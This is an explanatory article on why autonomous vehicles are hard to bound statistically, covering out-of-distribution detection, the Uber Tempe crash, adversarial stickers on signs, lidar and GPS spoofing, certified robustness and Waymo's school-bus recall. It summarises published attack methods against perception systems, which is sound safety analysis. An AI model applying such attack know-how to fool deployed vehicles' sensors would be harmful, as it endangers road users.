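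For example, a detector might give four familiar inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three unknown inputs scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The unknown input scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But catching all three unknowns requires a threshold no higher than 0.4, and at 0.4 one of the four familiar inputs causes a false alarm. Neither the AUROC nor this false-alarm rate accounts for how rare unknown objects are on the road, where even a low false-alarm rate could make most alarms false.

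### How the detectors work

**Confidence.** The simplest detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. The horse in the example above would raise no alarm, because its highest probability is 97.6%. Using the highest raw score instead would preserve the difference between a good match and three bad ones, which softmax removes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such change solves the underlying problem, because these scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits. A distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist produces high uncertainty although both classes are familiar, while an unknown object that shares a decisive feature with one class produces very little.

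**Distance.** Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each picture. For every known class c, they find the average feature vector μ_c of the training pictures, and they measure how far a new vector e lies from it:

d = (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, and the formula scales each deviation relative to that variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to d, while the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest d over all classes.

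A network trained to separate certain classes may not learn features that are unnecessary for that task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the distance score detected the dogs barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537.

The same team tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unknown pictures, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder collections. They treat the remaining error as irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have done a little better. Using only the most informative features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the features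 that worked best for one collection of unknowns made detection worse on others, and a developer cannot know in advance which unknowns a system will encounter.

Developers can model the training pictures themselves instead of using a classifier's features. A density model estimates how probable a picture is, while an autoencoder compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. A low probability or a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input. These methods don't depend on class labels, but they can miss unusual pictures that are easy to model. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which are smoother and simpler, than to pictures like those in the training data. An autoencoder can likewise make a good copy of an object that wasn't in its training data if the object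 consists of ordinary edges and surfaces.

**Training with outliers.** Developers can also collect miscellaneous pictures and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given one. Each of the three road classes would then get about a third. This method, called outlier exposure, works best for unknown objects that resemble those in the collected pictures. Including horses and cows may give some protection against deer but little against a fallen wind-turbine blade. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure also leaves the detector measuring uncertainty about labels. They make the same criticism of adding an explicit "unseen" class, combining several networks, and using larger models and more data.

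### Road scenes and vision-language models

Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses pictures that contain one main object. A self-driving car's software first has to find the objects in a wide scene, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that few OOD methods exist for that harder task. If the software treats a horse as part of the background, it never creates an object for the OOD detector to score.

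Road-anomaly benchmarks avoid this step by requiring a score for every pixel. In 2021 Robin Chan and colleagues introduced SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that includes 100 pictures of road scenes with unusual objects such as animals or strange vehicles. The software receives a high mark if the pixels of those objects score higher than the rest. Counting pixels gives most weight to large or close objects. The same tyre covers about 100 times as many pixels at 10 m as at 100 m, so a method can detect 95% of all anomalous pixels and still miss most of the distant obstacles, which a fast car needs to detect. Chan and colleagues therefore also score whole objects.

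Another approach uses vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned web pictures and can measure how well a picture matches any phrase. A developer can compare the object in the road with "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and also with thousands of words that are not on the car's list, such as "horse" and "mattress". If one of the unlisted words fits best, the system treats the object as unknown. This is an improvement for objects that are missing from the car's list but common on the web, because the network has probably learned to tell such objects apart, as with dogs and cats.

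The improvement also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A horse may not be on the car's list of labels, but the model was probably trained on many thousands of images of horses. A high score therefore shows that the model can recognise familiar objects missing from the list, but not how well it handles objects that were also rare or absent on the web, such as a newly launched type of delivery vehicle.

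### What an algorithm can learn without examples of the unknown

These weaknesses might be temporary. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues published a mathematical answer to the question of whether a better algorithm could remove them, and they extended it in 2024. In the later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li et al., 2024), they assume that the algorithm trains only on labelled examples of the known classes. In use, a share π of the inputs comes from another distribution, and the developer knows neither π nor that distribution. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more training examples, approaches the lowest error possible for its type of classifier. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

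If known and unknown objects can occur in any combination, no algorithm can always learn the best policy for accepting or rejecting them, for any non-trivial type of classifier. This is because known and unknown objects can look the same. Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures of dogs but not coyotes, and some coyotes look exactly like some dogs. Given a picture that could show either animal, the classifier should accept it as a dog if coyotes make up 1% of the animals it encounters in use, but reject it if they make up 90%. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot learn from them which choice is right, however many it gets.

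Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible even without overlap. This result applies to families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many points a family can label in every possible way. Common neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension. The family must also be able to reject any given input and to accept infinitely many. Learning would require the family to contain a boundary between any two separate sets of inputs, and a family of limited capacity cannot contain them all.

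The theorems allow detection to be learned under narrower conditions. For fully connected networks, when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, and the network would need enough capacity to draw almost any boundary among them. In a more practical case, the developer has a fixed, finite set of possible distributions for the known data. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single classifier comes close to the lowest possible error on both the known inputs and every allowed kind of unknown input. This is plausible when the unknown pictures differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm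 to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability and show that several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. In learning theory generally, a uniform guarantee means that the same number of examples is enough in every case, whereas under a non-uniform guarantee the number may depend on the case. A non-uniform guarantee gives some hope that a method will eventually work on a given street. It is less useful for setting a bound, because a developer who doesn't know which case the street presents cannot tell when the training data are sufficient.

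### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Even a perfect OOD detector might miss important errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Their example is a network that labels 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly and still labels 80.4% correctly when the brightness is doubled.

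If a developer counts the brightened pictures as OOD, a perfect detector rejects all of them and accepts all the originals. Out of 1,000 pictures of each kind, it would catch 196 errors among the brightened pictures but also discard 804 correct answers, and it would miss all 63 errors among the originals. Its AUROC for OOD detection would be a perfect 1, although it would miss about a quarter of all errors. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD collection. They found that very good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety and don't reliably identify the monitor that catches errors best.

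Defenders of OOD detection can reply that unfamiliarity is at least a useful warning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* gives the usual rationale that networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. It adds that aviation regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have stressed the need for this kind of monitoring. Hodge and colleagues also point out that a safety argument holds only under the conditions it assumes, so the operator needs to know when the system has left those conditions, even if the network happens to give the right answer. For that purpose, at least some of the 804 alarms about correctly labelled pictures are useful, because nobody had evidence in advance that those answers would be right.

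A wrong label is not always dangerous either. Mistaking a bus for a lorry rarely matters, but mistaking a child for a plastic bag could be fatal. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) partly measures these consequences by scoring the decision to accept or reject a label. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for a cyclist, 10% for a pedestrian and 30% for something unknown. Accepting the label "cyclist" has a 40% chance of being wrong, and rejecting the object as unknown has a 70% chance. If all errors are equally bad, the system should accept. If mistaking an unknown object for a cyclist is ten times as bad as any other error, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.1 for accepting and 0.7 for rejecting, so the system should reject. The 30% is the difficult part, because it depends on an assumption about how common unknown objects are and what they look like.

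### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows that a system needs more than a label for unknown objects. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed. The system reported no sensor faults, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

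| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
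| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and so lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

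The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at about 20 m/s. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed about 29 m to stop, plus some distance for the braking force to build up. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 m away and needed at least 27 m to stop. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

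The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was visually distracted, The Nation Thailand reported. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. The software's errors explain why the car needed her to intervene. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

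Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A better out-of-distribution detector might only have labelled her "other" more consistently, and the software would still have treated her as stationary. Tracking movement separately from the label would have helped, whatever the object was.

### Detection rates on chosen unknowns

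If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 unknown objects in a benchmark, a standard confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 94% to 96%. That interval applies only to further objects drawn in the same way from the same collection.

The 1,000 pictures might show 20 kinds of object, 50 of each, and the detector might catch every kind except mattresses, which it always misses. On a road where mattresses make up 60% of the unknown objects, it would catch only 40% of those objects. A developer who knew how common each kind was on the road could correct for this by weighting the kinds accordingly.

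No weighting can correct for kinds of object that are missing from the benchmark. If the missing kinds make up a share u of the unknown objects on the road, and the detector catches 95% of the rest, its overall detection rate is guaranteed to be only (1 − u) × 95%. With u at 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. The developer doesn't know u, so the guaranteed minimum could be close to zero. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that this is a practical concern, since tuning the features for one collection of unknowns reduced detection on others.

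Adding more pictures of the same 20 kinds narrows the statistical range without reducing u. Guérin and colleagues point out that building an OOD test set always involves subjective choices about what counts as OOD. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, write that average scores on fixed datasets hide local failures. The depot's operator can keep u near zero by checking what comes through the gate. On a public road, u can rise whenever a company launches a new kind of vehicle or a trailer sheds an unusual load.

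## Inputs made to deceive sensors and classifiers

Engineers can at least try to estimate how often accidental hazards occur, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. But someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can test stickers on similar software until one works, then put it on a sign at a busy junction. The car's error rate on ordinary signs therefore doesn't predict how often it will miss the altered one.

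An adversarial input is one designed to make a system err. It may be a sticker, a laser pulse, a false radio signal or, for an AI agent, a sentence planted on a web page. Attackers look for the worst case, so a useful bound must cover it by proving that no change from a stated set can alter the system's output. On a street, however, an attacker can make changes outside that set.

### Searching for the failure

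Training adjusts a neural network's internal weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Here f is the network, x is the original picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss and δ is the change. The set Δ contains the changes the attacker may make. Researchers often define it as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount, so that a person would not notice the difference.

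A simplified classifier shows how much more a deliberate search achieves than random noise. It multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If the total falls by 5, it no longer labels the image "stop sign". Random noise that raises or lowers each value by 0.01 mostly cancels out, typically moving the total by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000, or 0.1. A fall of 5 is 50 times that, so engineers could test random noise for years without seeing a failure. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to raise or lower each value by the same 0.01 so that every change lowers the total. The total then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 10.

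Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks behave enough like linear models for many small changes to an input to add up to a large change in the output. Calculating those changes directly requires the network's weights (white-box access). An attacker without them can query the system repeatedly, or can prepare the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Most companies that own commercial car software keep its weights secret, so transfer is the realistic route for an outsider.

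A sticker on a road sign has to work under conditions that the attacker does not control. The camera approaches it from 50 m to 5 m, at changing angles, in sun or shade, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The attacker therefore looks for one pattern p that gives a high average loss over many simulated views:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x, p)), y) over views t, for p in P

To fool a network with a sticker on a sign, an attacker can search the patterns that fit on the sign and can be printed for the one with the highest average success rate across random combinations of distance, angle, lighting and blur. Anish Athalye and colleagues named this method "expectation over transformation". A sticker that fools the network in 99% of pictures at one distance but only 10% at each of three others succeeds 32% of the time on average, so the attacker would do better with one that manages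 60% at all four.

### Altered signs on production cars

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), cites stickers on traffic signs as evidence that attacks can work across different networks and conditions. Most such experiments used research networks. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently deceived a commercial system in real driving.

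Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera with stickers and prepared each on two public neural networks, which made six attacks on each pair, or 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun.

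In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two it worked all three times, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. None of the six attacks worked against that car's speed-limit recognition.

Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models they tested still registered the sign. To fool such a car, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack independently succeeds at each with a probability of 90%, it hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same memory makes a fake sign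 more effective, because the car needs to detect it only once. With a 10% chance of detection at each of ten moments, the car registers the fake sign 65% of the time. When the team rescored earlier hiding attacks in this way, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that missed stop signs had it. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about one test in 16. The stickers came from methods designed for other networks, so the study only tests how well published attacks work when copied. An attacker who bought one of these cars to practise on might do better.

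### False and missing lidar returns

If an attacker shines a laser at a lidar, the receiver may record that light instead of the echo of the lidar's own pulse. The attacker can use this to hide a real object or add one that does not exist. The equipment needs a clear view of the lidar and has to stay aimed at it while the car moves. Earlier experiments achieved this only at speeds up to 5 km/h.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the same conference in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracks a lidar from 110 m away. On a private road, they drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and tried to remove the pedestrian from the lidar's data. They tested one lidar without pulse fingerprinting and one with it. Pulse fingerprinting checks whether returning light matches the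 pattern the lidar sent out. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars interfering with each other. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detection software missed the pedestrian in attacks at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting, no attack | No fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
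| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The result for the first lidar is strong. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 60 km/h needs about 20 m to stop, plus any distance it travels before braking, so detecting the pedestrian again at 20 m is too late. The result for the second lidar is harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 m, its software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The 50% in the last row is therefore not evidence of an effect, but the attack clearly made a difference at longer distances.

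A person drove the car in those runs. The team also attacked a small vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware, at much lower speeds. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car that it had stopped for when not under attack, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that was not there. Adding the wall required a lidar that scans in a predictable order, and many newer models prevent this by varying their timing at random. Sato and colleagues say that the removal attack leaves a distinctive noise pattern that software should be able to detect, and that slowing down in response might make a crash less severe.

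Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, why a false object may also need to move. A stationary false obstacle must be very close to make a car brake hard, and false objects within 5 m are difficult to create on modern lidars. A false vehicle farther away could have the same effect if it appears to be heading into the car's path, because the prediction software extends its movement over the next few seconds. This requires the false object to stay consistent over many scans. The analysis is based on diagrams that experts drew by hand for each attack, so it identifies plausible routes to an accident but does not estimate their likelihood.

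Mirrors can deceive a lidar without any electronics. A lidar calculates the position of a surface as if its pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror deflects the pulse onto a wall to the side, the lidar reports a surface behind the mirror, at the total distance the light travelled, and may record nothing where the mirror stands. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors in this way to make objects appear and disappear in the lidar data, and caused hazardous driving in tests with Autoware and in simulation. The attacker needs access only to the roadside, but the reflection shifts as the car approaches, which limits the effect.

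If a vehicle finds its position by matching lidar scans to a stored map, false points can shift the match sideways, so that the vehicle misjudges its position and steers wrongly. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studies such an attack from the roadside on a vehicle with a fixed route, such as an autonomous bus. It assumes that the attacker knows the route and the type of lidar, and that the vehicle finds its position by lidar alone. Streets with many distinctive features offered some protection, because the genuine points outweighed the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues report that false points which move in a coordinated way succeed much more often in such places. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar's position with one computed from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and cannot be affected by a laser. The comparison detected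 the attacks and reduced the position error, which suggests that the earlier results depend heavily on the assumption that the vehicle uses only lidar.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite positioning

A jammer drowns out signals from navigation satellites with noise on the same frequencies, and needs no access to the vehicle or knowledge of its software. The satellites are more than 20,000 km away, and Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their signal strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter of equal power 20 km away would produce a signal a million times as strong. Hills and the curve of the Earth protect receivers near the ground, but an aircraft at cruising height may be exposed to a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away.

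Spoofing replaces satellite navigation signals with counterfeits, from which the receiver calculates a false position. This takes more skill than jamming, because the counterfeits have to be consistent with each other and with what the receiver would normally pick up. In its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the airlines' trade association IATA considers spoofing the greater safety risk. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal, whereas spoofing sometimes triggers no warning. IATA names armed forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

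GPS interference is usually aimed at drones and missiles. According to Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, all sides in conflict zones use it to throw these weapons off course, and it also affects commercial vessels that are not the target. The available counts mostly cover vehicles that were not the target. IATA's figures come from aircraft recordings, and those for Latvia come from the country's air traffic service, as reported in bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

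| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Cases in Latvian airspace (bb.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | not given |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

An estimate of how often a drone would lose its position in Latvia, based on the country's 2022 figure, would have been too low by a factor of 49 three years later. The air traffic service considers the war in Ukraine the most likely cause. It counted 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier.

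Voluntary reports give a much lower rate of interference than recordings. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (2025) counts 36,253 reported events between January 2023 and September 2024, of which 10,497 were spoofing. That is 0.77 per 1,000 flights, against roughly 40 to 56 recorded signal losses per 1,000 in those years. The reports and recordings may cover different airlines, and some recorded losses have other causes, but a safety case based only on reports would probably miss most of the interference. Reported spoofing was 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while reported jamming was 67% higher, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

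Interference affected about 900 flights a day in April 2026, according to an estimate Hunt quotes from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it. Interference also occurs far from any front line. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) describes about 50 aircraft whose signals were disrupted for some 20 minutes in November. Seven of those bound for Schiphol Airport reported problems, and all landed safely using other equipment. One analysis placed the possible jammer at sea, 150 to 200 km north of the island of Texel, but the Dutch authorities had not established the cause.

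Interference with ships rose sharply when the US and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, the navigation systems of more than 1,100 commercial ships failed or gave false positions, some at airports or a nuclear power plant, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward. The firm's count had passed 1,650 by 7 March, according to The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*. In November an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure probably includes ships anchored or sailing nearby. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships, reported about 30 transits a day through the strait in late September, along with recurring interference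 in the Gulf.

The crews of these aircraft and ships can fall back on ground beacons, radar, charts and the view from the window. They also judge which instrument to disbelieve. Spoofing can set off a warning to pull up when an airliner is far from the ground, and Hunt reports that pilots sometimes switch the terrain alarm off. The president of an international pilots' federation worries that crews are becoming used to false warnings and may one day ignore a genuine one. An aircraft with no pilot would need a rule for ignoring its terrain alarm, and a spoofer who knew the rule could exploit it.

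Small drones have fewer alternatives to satellite navigation. A drone without satellite signals can estimate its movement by adding up its measured acceleration, but a constant error b in that measurement produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone would be 18 m off after one minute and 7.2 km off after 20 minutes, the length of the Dutch disruption. A camera that recognises landmarks can correct this over a town in daylight, but is little help over open water. The problem may also continue after the jamming stops. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that airborne receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure.

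### Whether such attacks matter in practice

Even if all these experiments are sound, stickers and lasers may not cause many accidents. Zhang and colleagues point out that deceiving one component does not guarantee harm. The error has to remain after the system compares data from other sensors and tracks objects over time, and it has to reach the planning software in a situation where it changes what the car does. A robotaxi that has a stop sign on its map may stop even if its camera misses the sign. Vandals also have simpler options, such as removing the sign or throwing a rock.

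The commercial sign tests support these points, but the 6.67% success rate is an average over attacks, and an attacker would not choose one at random. The best attack on the car whose stop-sign recognition failed succeeded in all three runs, which is the more relevant figure. An attacker who finds such a combination can reuse it on every car of that model, which a rock thrower cannot do. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to discredit driverless cars might find spoofing more attractive than vandalism because it targets the technology itself.

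The strength of the sceptical case depends on the car's software and sensors. The survey by Zhang and colleagues assumes separate modules for detection, tracking and planning, and leaves out systems in which one network turns camera images directly into driving actions. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that perception errors in camera-based systems rarely stay isolated, because perception outputs feed later stages with little human oversight. Camera-only cars have fewer independent sensors and checks that could catch an error, so the sceptical case is weaker for them than for robotaxis with several kinds of sensor.

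The sceptical view is wrong about interference with satellite navigation, which already affects hundreds of flights and ships a day. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe industry practice against GPS spoofing and other attacks that do not involve vision as relatively mature, which is hard to reconcile with airliners receiving false terrain warnings and taking half an hour to recover. But armed forces jam signals to protect themselves from drones, and jamming does not require finding a weakness in a classifier, so its spread is not evidence that attacks with stickers or lasers will follow. So far, the evidence for attacks on cameras and lidar comes from tests, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone will try.

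### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Developers can train a classifier on adversarial inputs, which makes it harder to fool, but a better search might still find inputs that succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in a stated set can alter the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for one such defence, randomised smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

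The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each value in the picture. If the most likely label has probability p_A under this noise, and the next most likely has probability p_B, no change shorter than R can alter the output:

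R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The length of a change is its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all values in the picture. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, developers often use the simpler, more cautious formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are labelled "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The guarantee works because moving the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Even in the worst direction, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the share labelled "stop sign" only from 90% to about 75%. At a length of 0.64, the share could fall to 50%, and another label might win.

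Developers don't know p_A exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. Increasing σ raises the radius, but the added noise makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against changes shorter than 0.5. The other 51% were misclassified or had no guarantee at that length.

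These lengths are small compared with the changes a person might make to a sign. A typical picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by 0.01 gives a change of length 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9, about six times the radius in the example. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 gives a length of 17.3, 27 times the radius. The classifier may still label both pictures correctly, but the proof does not cover them. For the proof to cover the sticker with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be about 4.5. Noise that strong is several times as large as the whole range from black to white and would make any sign unrecognisable.

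A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, and the label may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the classifier certifiably keeps giving the attacker's chosen label. A car that treated a large certified radius as evidence of a correct label could therefore assign more confidence to a well-made attack than to a genuine but faded road sign.

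Researchers can choose a set of changes that fits the threat better. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), ordinary Gaussian smoothing covers only changes within a fixed distance in every direction, and other kinds of noise give regions of other shapes. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi adapted smoothing to patches, with a guarantee that covers any pattern within a patch of a stated size. This is much closer to what someone with a printer can do. The guarantee still excludes a larger patch, a second patch elsewhere on the sign, and a tarpaulin over the whole sign. A guarantee about changes to the camera's picture also doesn't cover a mirror placed in front of the lidar.

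## Situations the designers did not provide for

A driverless car can identify everything around it correctly and still do the wrong thing. It may recognise a school bus with flashing red lights, stop for it, and then drive on while children are crossing. This can happen when two of the car's rules conflict or when none of them fits the situation.

An upper limit on how often a car's rules lead to a dangerous action would have to cover situations that nobody has encountered yet.

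Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which reports safety defects to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls consist mostly of software updates. In the recall reports, Waymo explains what the software did wrong and when the company changed it. Later reports and investigations show whether the problem came back.

### When driving rules conflict

Rules conflict even in ordinary driving. A driver should stay out of the oncoming lane, but may have to enter it to pass a parked lorry. Planning software can resolve such conflicts by giving each possible action a penalty for every rule it breaks and choosing the action with the lowest total.

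Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus. The penalty for driving past the bus is 10 points, and the penalty for blocking a bus or an ambulance is 20 points. The expected penalty for staying is therefore 20 points multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking one of them. If the prediction software estimates that probability at 10%, the expected penalty is 2 points and the car waits. If an update raises the estimate to 60%, the expected penalty is 12 points and the car drives past the bus, although nobody has changed a rule or a penalty.

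Engineers can prevent this by ranking the rules, so that a car never passes a stopped school bus to avoid the risk of blocking another vehicle. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", which rank some pairs of rules and may leave others unranked. A ranking makes a car's choices easier to predict, but the engineers still have to get it right. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and the right order for a pair can depend on the circumstances. "Do not cross a solid line" normally matters more than "do not delay other traffic", but not when a police officer is waving the car across.

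### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it finishes loading or unloading. Waymo also programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two rules conflict if the software calculates that a waiting car is blocking the bus.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which had existed for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After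 the update, some cars calculated that they might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on to get out of the way.

Testing the prediction software alone might not have revealed the fault, because a new method can predict other vehicles' movements more accurately on average and still be wrong more often about stationary school buses. The error became dangerous only because another part of the software acted on it.

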